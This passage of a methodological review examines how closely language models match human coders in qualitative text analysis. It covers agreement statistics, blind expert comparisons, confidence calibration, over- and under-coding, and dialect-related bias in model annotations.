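Tang and colleagues found that the instructions needed refining before step-by-step reasoning was added, because adding it to the unrefined prompt lowered agreement from 69% to 63%. The refined prompt did much better on the five transcripts used to choose it (kappa 0.74) than on the 60 new ones (kappa 0.49).

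Tang and colleagues also report AC1, but those figures are hard to interpret. The refined prompt has an AC1 of 0.87 and raw agreement of 76%, yet a statistic that subtracts chance agreement cannot exceed raw agreement. They may have used a weighted version that gives partial credit for near misses. They also don't report how often the two experts agreed before discussion, so it is unclear whether a kappa of 0.61 is close to what a third expert would have achieved.

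*Large language models for thematic analysis in healthcare research* (Hill, Dahil and colleagues, 2026) compared both language models and human coders with a panel of three researchers. The data came from a two-hour focus group in which seven people with long-term health conditions discussed a proposed AI tool for encouraging physical activity. The panel read the transcript, wrote ten codes and agreed on where each applied. Two other researchers then coded the transcript without seeing the panel's answers or the models' output. ChatGPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and QualiGPT, a set of prompts for running qualitative analysis in ChatGPT, also coded it without seeing the panel's answers. Each coder made 1,240 yes-or-no decisions about whether a code applied.

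The last row of the table, which is not from the study, shows what a coder would have scored by always answering no, given that the panel's codes applied in 7.8% of cases.

| Coder | Agreement with panel | AC1 | Kappa | Share of panel's codes found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human analyst 1 | 91.7% | 0.91 | 0.25 | 28% |
| Human analyst 2 | 93.8% | 0.93 | 0.42 | 41% |
| ChatGPT-5 | 93.5% | 0.93 | 0.31 | 27% |
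| Claude 4 Sonnet | 93.8% | 0.93 | 0.35 | 31% |
| QualiGPT | 93.3% | 0.93 | 0.34 | 33% |
| Always answers no | 92.2% | 0.92 | 0 | 0% |

Hill and colleagues conclude that the models were non-inferior to the analysts, meaning that the models' AC1 was not lower than the analysts' by more than 0.03, a margin fixed in advance. A coder that never assigned a code would have had about the same AC1 as the average analyst, well within the margin, so passing the test is very weak evidence of good coding. The finding that ChatGPT-5 and Claude were statistically superior is also very weak evidence, since it rests on a difference of about 0.01.

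Kappa and the share of codes found are more informative. On both measures, the models fall within the range of the two analysts or just outside it, which supports the claim that they were comparable. But the analysts and the models all did poorly. The average analyst found about a third of the codes the panel had marked, and the average model found slightly fewer.

Hill and colleagues also had the analysts and the models develop their own codes, and a researcher rated from 1 to 5 how well each set matched the panel's. The analysts averaged 3.6 and 4.1, while ChatGPT-5 averaged 4.1, QualiGPT 3.9 and Claude 3.6. The team also checked the quotations that the models gave as evidence and found that 1.2% did not support the code at all. The error rate was 12.4% when it included quotations that only partly supported the code and remarks by the facilitators, which the models had been instructed not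 to use.

*Multimodule Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration Pipeline for Large Language Model–Assisted Thematic Analysis* (Bai and Finkelstein, 2026) tested even newer models: GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models analysed patient interviews from three studies of home exercise programmes, and software scored how close in meaning each model's themes were to the original researchers' themes. Opus came closest, with a best score of about 0.89 in each study, where 1 would be identical. The scores don't measure agreement on codes, and themes drawn from the same interviews will share a good deal of vocabulary anyway. Opus also produced the most themes, which gave the software more candidates to match.

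Newer models now come close to human coders on short posts with one clear answer. There is less evidence for long conversations and codes that need interpretation. None of these studies ran an old and a new model on the same human-coded interviews, so the kappas of 0.3 to 0.6 can't show how much models have improved on such material.

### What predicts agreement

The clearest pattern is that models agree less with human coders when a code requires more interpretation. Both reviews cite Sakaguchi and colleagues (2025), who had GPT-4 analyse Japanese interviews. It agreed with the researchers more than 80% of the time on descriptive themes such as "personal experience", and about 30% of the time on themes such as "fate". Balt and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern when they used Llama 3 70B to code interviews about people who had died by suicide. The model was 84% accurate on yes-or-no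 codes overall, but did worse on behaviour and relationships than on concrete facts. Pangakis and Wolken report that GPT-4 did well on tasks close to summarising and badly when it had to distinguish national, racial and religious identities or infer the context of a conversation.

Many of the codes that are hard for models are also hard for people. In the focus group, the code for involving patients in design had an average kappa of 0.15 for the analysts and 0.02 for the models, while the code for privacy concerns averaged 0.64 for the analysts and 0.45 for the models. The code for trust and mistrust averaged 0.27 for the analysts and 0.32 for the models, but the two analysts individually scored 0.05 and 0.49. The big exception was a code for how people and AI interact in health care, on which the models averaged 0.50 and the analysts 0.11. Most of these figures are very uncertain because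 there were only 124 passages and the codes were rare.

Codes that are concrete for a person can still be difficult for a model. GPT-3.5 got hashtags wrong very often, and in one case it justified its answer by citing a hashtag that wasn't in the tweet. A simple text search would have been more reliable than either the human or the model.

Sarcasm separates strong models from weak ones. Haman found that the 59 models recognised, on average, 52% of sarcastic posts in the balanced half of ContentBench and at least 93% of posts in every other category. In one post, the writer claimed to be "deeply impressed" by a mindfulness trial that had raised exam results by 0.8 points out of 100. Only 11 models labelled it sarcastic, and the others treated it as sincere praise. Llama 3.2 3B, which is small enough to run on an ordinary computer, matched 76% of the labels in the balanced half and 4% in the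 sarcastic half, while several of the best models labelled every post in the sarcastic half correctly. Teams that must use a local model for confidentiality therefore can't assume that results from larger commercial models will carry over.

*Text Annotation via Inductive Coding* (Parfenova, Marfurt and colleagues, 2025) compared three experts with six open models. Each coder wrote a short code for 15 sentences, and the experts then rated one another's codes and the models'. The models' codes received higher ratings than the experts' on easy sentences but lower ratings on difficult ones, which were usually longer. This evidence is limited because 15 sentences is a very small sample, agreement was low (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.2), and the models had at most eight billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

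The effect of the number of codes is harder to isolate. GPT-3.5 agreed with people less when it chose among 28 climate claims than among five news topics, but so did the second human team, and the claims were also subtler. Allowing several labels per text also matters, because coders then make a yes-or-no decision on each code, and the cases where both mark a code absent raise raw agreement and AC1. Errors still accumulate across a text. In the interviews with teachers, GPT-4.1's best prompt got 81% of individual scores right but all four right in only 45% of transcripts, close to the 43% (0.81⁴) expected if errors were independent.

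Models also tend to agree less with human coders on longer texts. With the refined prompt, the transcripts that GPT-4.1 scored entirely correctly averaged 108 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the rest averaged 200. For covariance, the idea that two quantities change together, the model was sometimes more accurate on longer transcripts, perhaps because a teacher needs several sentences to show it.

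The wording of the prompt can matter as much as the material. Kempny and colleagues cite López-Pérez and colleagues (2025), whose kappas rose from 0.47 to above 0.79 as they refined their prompt for coding how people manage one another's emotions. Pangakis and Wolken got only marginal gains from refining their prompts. Refinement probably helps most when the original prompt left out a rule the human coders were using, and does little when the prompt included the rule but the model couldn't apply it.

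There is much less evidence on language. The low agreement on "fate" may be due to the Japanese language, Japanese culture or the abstractness of the theme, and the comparison doesn't show which. Gierbolini-Rivera describes a local Llama 3.1 model that successfully extended an earlier human analysis to texts in several languages, and a smaller model, Mistral-7B, whose themes changed noticeably with translation. Both reviews searched only for publications in English, so they will have missed some relevant work.

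### What a low score can mean

In the focus-group study, Claude had a kappa of 0.35, and two experienced researchers had 0.25 and 0.42 on the same task. Claude's low score could be due to the model, but the researchers' similar scores suggest the codebook as another possible cause. The panel wrote its codes after reading the transcript and could discuss them, whereas the researchers and the models had only the written codebook. If the definitions did not capture the panel's shared understanding, nobody outside the panel could have reproduced its codes.

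The reference labels may also be flawed. Agreement within the panel was 99% before the final discussion, with a kappa of 0.93, but the second researcher reviewed the first one's coding instead of coding a blank transcript. A reviewer can easily accept a defensible code that they would not have chosen alone, so these figures don't prove that the codebook was clear and aren't comparable with the analysts' scores.

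Sometimes the text shows that the human code used as the reference is wrong. Two human coders decided that a tweet about ending DACA, the American programme that protects some immigrants who arrived as children, did not mention immigration. GPT-3.5 coded it as a mention and gave the programme as the reason. Chew and colleagues found this convincing, but the model's code still counts as an error in the agreement statistics.

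In other cases the reference code is only one reasonable choice. For the sentence "I can ask the voice assistant what the weather is like", the reference code in Parfenova and colleagues' study was "weather". The models wrote codes such as "weather forecast", while the experts wrote "functional usage", "device feature" and "voice command". A researcher studying how people use voice assistants would probably prefer the experts' codes. Five of the six models had also trained on 900 examples from the same collection, so they had learned what its codes usually looked like. The experts had not seen the reference codes before writing their own.

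If a second person codes independently from the same written codebook, the result gives some idea of how high a model could be expected to score. By auditing the codebook, the team can find rules it never wrote down. Neither check settles who was right about the DACA tweet, because that requires someone to judge the disputed codes on their merits, preferably an expert who doesn't know which came from a person and which from a model.

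## Blind comparisons that do not assume the human coders are right

An agreement study scores the model against human codes, so it can't show that the human codes were worse. Thomas, Borchers and Koedinger (2025), in *Beyond Agreement*, argued that researchers in educational AI rely too heavily on agreement, because consensus alone is a weak test of labels for complex, subjective material. Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Quality*, tested this argument by asking an outside expert to choose between sets of codes without knowing which came from a person and which from a model.

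### One expert and 855 pairs

The texts were 2,560 messages between school educators and an AI platform. The codebook had 72 codes, such as "grading" and "unit planning", and a message could get several codes or none. Three people with backgrounds in education coded the messages after three rounds of practice and discussion. All three coded the same set of about 285 messages. Five models used the same codebook, with definitions the human coders had written.

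Suppose a teacher asks for a lesson on photosynthesis in which pupils come up with their own questions. A human coder assigns "entire lesson planning", and a model assigns that code plus "inquiry and deep questions". They share one of the two codes, so their Jaccard overlap is 0.5, and an agreement study would count the extra code as the model's mistake. In the blind comparison, the expert read each message with the two sets of codes in random order, then preferred one set or judged both or neither adequate. The expert had a doctorate in education and school teaching experience, and had taken no part in the coding.

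Mean overlap was 0.52 between two people and 0.30 between a person and a model. Of the 555 pairs that matched a person with a model, the expert decided 515 and preferred the human codes in 265 of those (51.5%, 95% confidence interval 47.0% to 55.9%). That interval allows for a modest advantage on either side, but not for the large human advantage that the overlap figures would usually be taken to show. Part of the difference in overlap may come from the practice rounds, where the human coders talked through borderline cases, while the models had only the written codebook.

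The even split is an average over very different models.

| Model | Mean overlap with human coders | Expert preferred the model's codes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.32 | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.34 | 57.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.33 | 49.1% |
| GPT-4o | 0.23 | 39.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.28 | 37.3% |

Each percentage comes from just over 100 decided pairs, so it could be off by about ten points. The main result depends on which models Liu and colleagues included. The expert preferred the models in 55% of pairs involving the first three models, but in only 39% of those involving the last two.

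The table also suggests that agreement was more useful than the study's title implies. The three models with the highest overlap were also the three the expert liked most. Overlap was a fair guide to which model to choose, but it wrongly suggested that the best models coded worse than people.

Liu and colleagues ranked all eight coders with a Bradley-Terry model, which estimates a score for each competitor from the results of paired contests. The chance that the expert prefers coder i to coder j depends only on the gap between their scores:

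P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(sᵢ − sⱼ))

Opus scored highest, at 0.351, followed by the best human coder at 0.288. The formula predicts that the expert would prefer Opus in about 52% of comparisons between the two, which is no real difference. GPT-4o came last at −0.524, and the expert would prefer Opus to it about 71% of the time. GPT-5.5 and Gemini Flash ranked above two of the three human coders, and Haiku ranked below all three. For a team with this codebook, choosing the wrong model would have harmed the coding far more than choosing a good model over a good human coder.

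### Codes on which the expert took a side

Liu and colleagues also looked at contested codes, which appeared in only one of the two sets. They calculated how often the expert preferred the set that contained the code.

| Code | When a person had applied it | When a model had applied it |
|---|---|---|
| English language arts skills | 30% | 61% |
| Entire lesson planning | 32% | 56% |
| Unit planning | 0 of 3 cases | 79% |
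| Inquiry and deep questions | 23% | 65% |
| Special education plans | 64% | 64% |
| Multimedia use for instruction | 71% | 35% |
| Summative assessments | 75% | 21% |
| Tiered scaffolding | 86% | 27% |

The models did badly on the last three codes, which depend on what a teacher is trying to achieve. To apply "summative assessments", for example, a coder has to work out whether a quiz will count towards a final result or only help the teacher see what pupils have learned. The expert thought the models assigned these codes too freely.

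The first three codes matter most to the study's argument, because the human coders agreed on them relatively well and the expert still sided with the models. Liu and colleagues conclude that the human coders shared a bias towards applying these codes too narrowly, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Overlap between the human coders on these codes was 0.48 to 0.56, which is high for this codebook but still means that when one coder used a code, another often didn't. If the coders had only been too cautious, the expert should also have approved of the code in the clear cases where they did use it. But the expert usually rejected the human set when it contained "English language arts skills", which looks more like a disagreement about what the code means.

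The percentages are also rough. The expert compared whole sets, so a code is credited whenever its set wins, even if the expert chose that set because of a different code. Half the codes had 18 contested cases or fewer. With nine human and nine model applications, a gap of at least 40 points between the two columns would appear about one time in ten if the expert chose at random. The gap for tiered scaffolding is harder to dismiss as chance than the gap for lesson planning.

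Liu and colleagues nevertheless use these results to divide the coding between models and people. They classify six codes as suitable for automation, 16 as suitable for a model with human review, 12 as better left to models and 15 as requiring people. Another team could copy the procedure, but copying the list would be unwise because it comes from one codebook and one expert, and nobody has tested it on new messages.

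### What a preference measures

An expert may prefer a set of codes because it is more accurate or because it contains more codes. The top three models assigned 1.64 to 2.10 codes per message, compared with 1.52 for the human coders. GPT-4o left 41% of messages without any code and came last. An expert who preferred longer lists would have produced a similar ranking. A preference for length can't be the whole explanation, since the expert often rejected sets in which a model had added codes for tiered scaffolding or summative assessments. Comparing only sets of equal size would help separate the effects of accuracy and length.

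There is good evidence that length can sway experts. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had practising lawyers compare legal documents that a model had written to different standards. In 300 pairs, the lawyers preferred the better document 70.3% of the time. Yang and colleagues then regenerated the weaker document to be longer than the better one, and the same lawyers preferred the better one only 43.7% of the time. The added text may have been useful, so this may not be purely a bias, but a preference for the longer document doesn't show that it was written to a higher standard.

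The same study gives some idea of how much a result can depend on a single verifier. A lawyer's choice between two standards of work matched the majority of the other lawyers 66% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. The preferences of Liu and colleagues' expert against GPT-4o and Haiku were too consistent to be guesses. Still, a second expert might well have sided with the human coders on some of the codes in the table, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge.

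Length and detail are a bigger problem in *AI versus human coding of NIH grant abstracts* (Alkhatib, Jiwa and colleagues, 2026). People and ChatGPT each read summaries of research grants on opioid overdose and described the innovation each project was testing. Four human coders and ChatGPT then rated the descriptions from 1 to 5 without being told who wrote them.

| Descriptions by | Detail, human raters | Detail, ChatGPT as rater | Relevance, human raters | Relevance, ChatGPT as rater |
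|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.33 | 2.60 | 3.24 | 2.89 |
| ChatGPT | 4.47 | 4.00 | 4.47 | 4.24 |

ChatGPT's descriptions scored more than a point higher than the human coders' on every measure. As a rater, ChatGPT did not favour its own descriptions significantly more than the human raters did, so self-preference is unlikely to explain the result. A preference for longer descriptions is a more plausible explanation. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) found that model judges preferred the longer of two summaries in about 74% of decided pairs. In the grant study, longer descriptions got higher ratings for both detail (r = 0.34) and relevance (r = 0.29).

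Alkhatib and colleagues argue that these correlations are too modest for length alone to explain ChatGPT's lead. That is fair, but the detail scale measured "richness and specificity", which a writer can usually increase by writing more. A research team that wants to group grants by type of intervention might need only "methadone treatment in jails", which would score poorly for detail next to a full paragraph on the same project. The relevance scale is closer to what a team needs, because it measured whether the description captured the innovation and left out extraneous material. But the human raters gave ChatGPT the same average on both scales, which may mean that both scores reflect a general good impression.

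The raters had also written the human descriptions, and they may have recognised their own work or ChatGPT's style. Alkhatib and colleagues say the ratings reflect perceived quality rather than correctness. The study is reasonable evidence that ChatGPT writes fuller descriptions, but weak evidence that it identifies innovations more accurately.

Low overlap with human coders could mean that a model codes badly or that it codes differently but equally well. Distinguishing the two requires a test that the human coders can also lose, such as a blind comparison, rather than an agreement study. In Liu and colleagues' study, the human coders lost about half of the blind comparisons.

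The drawback is that the verifier's reading of the codebook becomes the new standard. The study's expert had missed the discussions in which the human coders settled borderline cases. If the research team had deliberately narrowed a code there, the expert could easily have taken that for a mistake. The expert's preference also shows only that one set seemed better than the other, not that it was correct.

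### Texts that divide people and models alike

In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) used no verifier and instead examined which texts coders disagreed on. If models code worse than people, they should often make mistakes on texts that people find easy. Models should disagree with each other on the same texts that people do if the texts or the codebook are the problem.

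Thirteen models and the three authors, all doctoral students, coded 100 texts from each of 14 published political science studies, with one yes-or-no code per study. All followed the same written instructions, and the authors did not discuss difficult cases. In the seven studies where the authors agreed most, Krippendorff's alpha averaged 0.61 among the authors and ranged from 0.47 to 0.64 between them and every model except the old Mistral 7B. In the other seven, alpha was 0.28 among the authors and 0.29 to 0.44 between them and the same models.

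The models and the authors tended to disagree on the same texts that the authors disagreed on among themselves. In the first group of studies, models matched one author 89% of the time when the other two authors agreed, and 66% of the time when they didn't. The researchers also recruited 165 crowd workers, who agreed with the authors less often than the models did.

Researchers are not ideal referees of their own studies, so five political scientists who specialised in the subjects of two of the 14 studies coded some of the texts. Each coded 20 texts from one study: the ten on which the models agreed most and the ten on which they agreed least.

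| Agreement between | Texts where models agreed | Texts where models split |
|---|---|---|
| Two specialists | 93% | 60% |
| A specialist and an author | 90% | 56% |
| A specialist and a model | 90% | 56% |
| A specialist and a crowd worker | 68% | 66% |

On a yes-or-no question, 60% is not much better than chance. If a model differs from one specialist on such a text, another specialist may well differ too, so it makes little sense to count the difference as the model's error. The test was small, and its 40 texts were chosen from the two extremes, so it shows little about the texts in between.

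"Observational equivalence" is a stronger claim than these results support. Nakamura and colleagues had no training or practice on the codebooks, and for one code, emotive rhetoric in parliament, their alpha was slightly below zero. Matching the level of agreement between human coders is a low bar when they barely agree. Nakamura and colleagues accept that a trained team would probably have set a higher one. They got similar results with three codebooks written by other researchers, and in the two studies that allowed a comparison, their agreement was close to that of the original coders.

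A text that divides everyone may also have a right answer that many readers miss. The best evidence that ambiguity caused the disagreement comes from a study whose researchers rewrote the codebook with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases. Agreement among them (alpha) rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and most of the recent models improved as well. Two small models got worse, perhaps because they couldn't follow the longer instructions. In that study at least, the instructions caused much of what looked like coding error.

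### Choosing which codes people should check

If models disagree on the same texts that people disagree on, a team can send those texts to a person and spend less time on the rest. Liu and colleagues' data show the same pattern for individual codes. When only one of the five models assigned a code, a human coder had also assigned it 12% of the time. The figure rose with each additional model and reached 63% when all five agreed.

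The more common approach, according to *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026), is to ask a single model how confident it is and have people review the codes with low scores. This works only if the model's confidence tracks its accuracy, and how well it did so varied greatly between models in Liu and colleagues' study. Human coders had also assigned 17% of the codes in Opus's lowest confidence band and 83% of those it scored at 0.9 or above. GPT-4o never gave a score above 0.9, so a team that set its threshold there would have had to review everything. Gemini Flash's scores between 0.5 and 0.9 barely predicted human agreement. These figures take the human codes as the standard, which is odd because Liu and colleagues dispute that standard.

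Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, tested confidence more widely, using 19 language models and published reference labels. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. The table gives results for four of the models, as medians over 15 tasks.

| Model | Calibration error | Texts with confidence of 0.9 or more | Accuracy on those texts |
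|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.07 | 19% | 95% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.07 | 26% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.19 | 74% | 80% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.33 | 86% | 64% |

At a threshold of 0.9, a team using Luna would accept most of its labels without review, and more than a third of those labels would be wrong. A team using Fable would accept few wrong labels but would still have to review about four in five texts.

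Good results on one code don't carry over to the next, either. Ibrahim and Zaki also tested Jev, a commercial model designed to return a label with a probability. When Jev was at least 90% confident, it was right 98% of the time on figurative language but 38% of the time, close to chance, on empathy in peer-support conversations. It reached that level of confidence on 78% of the empathy texts. Ibrahim and Zaki therefore recommend checking confidence against a small labelled sample for each concept before relying on any threshold.

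Disagreement between models can be measured without relying on a model's rating of its own confidence. *A Confidence–Diversity Framework for Calibrating AI Judgement in Accessible Qualitative Coding Tasks* (Zhao and Liu, 2025) combined the two measures, using eight models and 71 interview segments. Together they predicted agreement between the models almost perfectly, and disagreement alone was the best predictor for individual decisions. This was almost inevitable because Zhao and Liu calculated both agreement and disagreement from the same eight votes. The results don't show that confidence is worthless or that disagreement identifies coding mistakes.

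The expert review is more informative. Three experts examined 266 cases in which models disagreed with the original human codes, and sided with the majority of the models in 87.6% of them. However, the codes were easy for models, and the segments came from only four people.

Whether reviewers see the models' labels for these cases also matters. In *Double Triangle Annotation*, they see two conflicting model outputs. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) describes a procedure that uses model disagreement to choose which texts experts code but hides the models' labels from them, so their codes remain an independent check.

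Neither procedure would catch a code that every model overlooks, because the models then agree that it is absent. In Liu and colleagues' study, this happened with 32% of the codes that human coders had assigned. Some of those may have been human mistakes, but a team can find out only by also checking a random sample of the texts on which the models agree.

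## Which way the models' coding errors run

If a model misses mistrust of doctors in 20 interviews and wrongly finds it in 20 others, its count of interviews that mention mistrust is still right. If it wrongly finds mistrust in 40 interviews and misses none, it makes the same number of errors, but the count is 40 too high, and coding more interviews won't correct it. Researchers call an error systematic when it runs in one direction or varies with a feature of the text or the speaker. To find such errors, they have to check which codes the model adds, which it misses and whose words it miscodes.

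### Over-coding

For *Analyzing Nurse Sentiment in a Dutch Regional Newspaper During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Van den Berkmortel, Westra and colleagues (2026) collected 317 articles and developed a codebook of ten codes. Two researchers and two models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, then applied it to the same 31 articles. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.70 between the two researchers, but only 0.49 between the lead researcher and GPT-5 and 0.51 with Gemini. Each model assigned about a third more codes than the human coding contained. The table shows seven of the ten codes.

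| Code | Human | GPT-5 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses are (emotionally) exhausted | 16 | 38 | 27 |
| Better internal conditions | 11 | 28 | 29 |
| Discrepancy between society and health care workers | 12 | 14 | 25 |
| Care takes a toll | 6 | 15 | 4 |
| External support | 19 | 18 | 21 |
| Problem-solving | 25 | 20 | 23 |
| The great resignation | 20 | 19 | 14 |
| All ten codes | 138 | 181 | 183 |

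The excess is very uneven across the codes. The first two codes account for 39 of GPT-5's 43 extra assignments, while both models used the last two codes less often than the researchers did. A team therefore couldn't correct the counts by scaling them all down by a quarter.

Some of the extra codes were plainly wrong. For example, both models coded a hospital spokesperson's remark about paperwork as evidence of exhausted nurses. Other extra codes may only reflect how the coders divided the text. A researcher could mark several neighbouring sentences as one quotation, while a model would code each sentence separately and raise the count. Van den Berkmortel and colleagues acknowledge that this may also explain part of the low alpha. However, they had already limited GPT-5's coding by telling it that not every sentence needs a code and dropping any code to which it gave a confidence below 0.80,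 so its original excess was larger.

A model can over-code even when it agrees with a human annotator as well as another human does. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) coded 1,500 survey answers about how an AI system should behave, using a list of values such as truthfulness and politeness. On a 10% sample, kappa was 0.49 between the two human annotators and 0.55 between a human annotator and the model, but the model applied the codes more liberally, so its counts were systematically higher. Nine of the ten most common values were the same in both sets of codes, which made the ranking safer to report than the percentages. The kappa of 0.55 may also be slightly inflated, because the first annotator had seen the model's output before coding and noticed that this made them more alert to one code, "Obedient".

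In earlier work, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale let a model build its own codebook as it read the answers one after another. The codes were useful at first, but as the number of answers grew, the codes became too broad or duplicated one another, and the model rarely corrected them. A code that is too broad will also apply to too many texts, although the researchers did not measure this.

When a model over-codes some codes more than others, it distorts comparisons between them. Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao (2023), in *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias*, studied interviews in which Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts talked about their hopes for their eldest child. Trained sociologists had coded 789 of the 2,407 interviews. GPT-3.5 and two versions of Llama 2 all over-coded most of the 19 codes. Secular aspirations, such as living with dignity,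 were about 1.2 times as common as religious ones in the sociologists' coding, but about three times as common in GPT-3.5's.

Some extra codes are correct ones that people overlooked. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of texts that reveal something about their speaker, reports several cases in which a model found a label that human annotators had missed. In one, the model took the Italian remark "This doesn't look vegetarian!" as a sign that the speaker was vegetarian. That reading is reasonable, but a coder who reacted only to the word "vegetarian" would have chosen the same label.

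### Missed codes

Models sometimes under-code instead. In the focus-group study by Hill and colleagues, the panel assigned codes in about 97 of 1,240 decisions. The published agreement figures imply that ChatGPT-5, Claude and QualiGPT each assigned only about 35 to 50, and that most of their errors were omissions. The two human analysts also under-coded, but less severely, assigning about 60 each.

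How researchers supply the text also affects what a model misses. When van den Berkmortel and colleagues first gave GPT-5 all 31 articles at once, it skipped some and left out sections of others, especially towards the end of long articles. They then submitted the articles one at a time to prevent this, and the over-coding in the table comes from that procedure.

In their focus group study of medical students, DeRegnaucourt and colleagues separated wrongly applied codes, which they called misfires, from overlooked codes, which they called misses.

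| | People assigned the code | People did not |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o assigned the code | 94 | 57 misfires |
| GPT-4o did not | 28 misses | 2,173 |

GPT-4o assigned 151 codes, about a quarter more than the 122 that people assigned. It missed 23% of the codes people had assigned, but added a code in only 2.6% of the decisions where people had left it off. The added codes still outnumbered the missed ones because there were 18 times as many chances to add a code as to miss one.

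The same imbalance may explain much of the over-coding in other studies, because most codes apply to only a small share of the text. A model under-codes a rare code only if it almost never applies that code where it doesn't belong. ChatGPT-5 came close to this in the study by Hill and colleagues, misapplying a code in roughly 1% of the decisions where the panel had not used it.

### Presence and significance

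Van den Berkmortel and colleagues suggest instead that models code a concept whenever it is present in a sentence, while people ask whether it matters to the article. For example, both models coded exhaustion in a remark that isolating patients put extra strain on staff. In an article mainly about how full the wards were, a human coder could reasonably leave that sentence uncoded. The explanation fits the counts, but they proposed it after seeing those counts and did not test it.

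*Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding* (Dunivin, Noori and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing this. GPT-4o applied six codes to 3,149 emails in which members of the Apache Software Foundation, which supports open-source software, discussed whether projects had succeeded after a probationary period. In a first test, F1 ranged from 0.74 to 1.00. One of the researchers then read 60 of GPT-4o's assignments for each code and found many more errors than expected from those scores. The other columns of the table come from a random sample of 150 emails.

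| Code | GPT-4o's assignments that were wrong | Emails coded by people | Emails coded by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentor engagement | 53% | 4% | 5% |
| Technical and market | 47% | 5% | 4% |
| Cultural alignment | 27% | 11% | 16% |
| Policy compliance | 20% | 29% | 33% |
| Community vitality | 12% | 21% | 25% |
| Corporate involvement | 8% | 9% | 9% |

The first test was too favourable partly because the team had deliberately included more emails to which the codes applied. The table also shows that a model can make many wrong assignments without over-coding. Nearly half of GPT-4o's "technical and market" assignments were wrong, but it missed about as many correct ones, so the total was roughly right.

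Some of the errors were what van den Berkmortel and colleagues would predict. A member might argue about whether a certain policy was really a requirement, without saying whether the project complied with it, and GPT-4o would code the email as "policy compliance". Such errors affected 17% of the assignments for that code. For the two worst codes, the main problem was that GPT-4o violated the written definition. For instance, it coded "mentor engagement" when the email's author had only mentioned being a mentor, although the codebook required a judgement on the quality of the mentoring. This is also a case of presence without significance, but one that the codebook explicitly ruled out.

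Dunivin and colleagues then had GPT-4o review its own code assignments with instructions that described these mistakes. F1 rose from 0.55 to 0.79 for mentor engagement and from 0.52 to 0.69 for the technical code, so GPT-4o distinguished mentions from relevant claims fairly often once the prompt pointed out the difference. The team acknowledges that its original codebook had not stressed that an email must use a theme to support a claim about the project, so the errors were partly due to unclear instructions.

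The medical education study fits the explanation less well. GPT-4o did not assign "history taking" to an excerpt containing the words "being able to practice that history-taking", which is hard to explain if it codes whatever is present. It also applied "excitement" to long passages in which students described features they would like. The coders had not seen excitement there, but on a second reading they agreed that many of the passages had an excited tone, so in those cases the model had interpreted more than they had.

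A direct test would put the same sentence about tired nurses in two articles, one about exhaustion and one about hospital finances. If the explanation is right, people should code the sentence less often in the second article, while models should code it equally often in both. None of these studies ran this test.

### Errors that vary with the speaker

Over-coding does more damage when it affects some people's words more than others'. Ashwin and colleagues tested whether errors in coding their refugee interviews were related to characteristics such as refugee status, education, sex and income. The language models' errors were related to these characteristics for many of the 19 codes, while those of small classifiers trained on the sociologists' codes were related for only one, about what chance would produce. GPT-3.5's coding suggested that parents were more likely to have low educational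 ambitions for sons, a difference that the sociologists' coding did not show.

These errors can arise without prejudice. The model in the earlier example finds 80% of the excerpts that express mistrust and wrongly marks 6.3% of the rest, whoever is speaking. If mistrust occurs in 5% of one group's excerpts and 20% of another's, it will mark 10% and 21% as mistrustful, overstating mistrust by five points in the first group and one point in the second. Such uniform error rates can shrink a real difference between groups but can't create one. If the sociologists were right that parents did not differ in this way, GPT-3.5 must have made different errors when parents talked about sons.

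The material was also difficult, because the models read machine translations of short answers, averaging about 14 words, and saw each exchange separately. Ashwin and colleagues reach the same conclusion in the 2025 journal version, which also covers Llama 3, but that model is from 2024.

Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested 19 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and found evidence of a related problem. One experiment used 35 pairs of short texts. Both texts in a pair had the same content, but one was in Standard American English and the other in African American Vernacular English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar. The models answered yes-or-no questions about each text or its author. The table shows how the share of yes answers changed when the text was in the dialect.

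| Question | Average change, in percentage points | Models that changed in this direction |
|---|---|---|
| Professional tone | −77 | 19 of 19 |
| Educated speaker | −69 | 19 of 19 |
| Hireable | −31 | 19 of 19 |
| Intelligent | −18 | 16 of 19 |
| Expresses anger | +15 | 19 of 19 |
| Toxic | +9 | 18 of 19 |

The largest gap is the hardest to interpret, since many people would define a professional tone partly by standard English. The results for anger and toxicity are more worrying for researchers because the content was identical. They are also less certain, because they rest on 20 pairs of messages and the anger gap was statistically significant in only nine of the models. Törnberg produced the dialect versions by applying a list of grammatical features, so they may not read like natural speech. The experiment also had no human labels, so it can't show whether trained coders would have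 done better.

In another experiment, Törnberg changed only the first name in a short biography, and the gaps were much smaller. Black names made the models 1.2 points more likely to call the person aggressive and 6 points less likely to call them self-disciplined. Asian names made the models 4.3 points more likely to call the person intelligent and 3.6 points less likely to call them confident. Of 2,964 comparisons, 116 were statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

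Every model was slightly more likely to call a person hireable if they had a Black name, by 3 points on average, but less likely if they wrote in the dialect. Törnberg suggests that developers have corrected for the best-known test of hiring discrimination, which compares names. A research team that checked its model coder only by swapping names could therefore miss a much larger effect of dialect.

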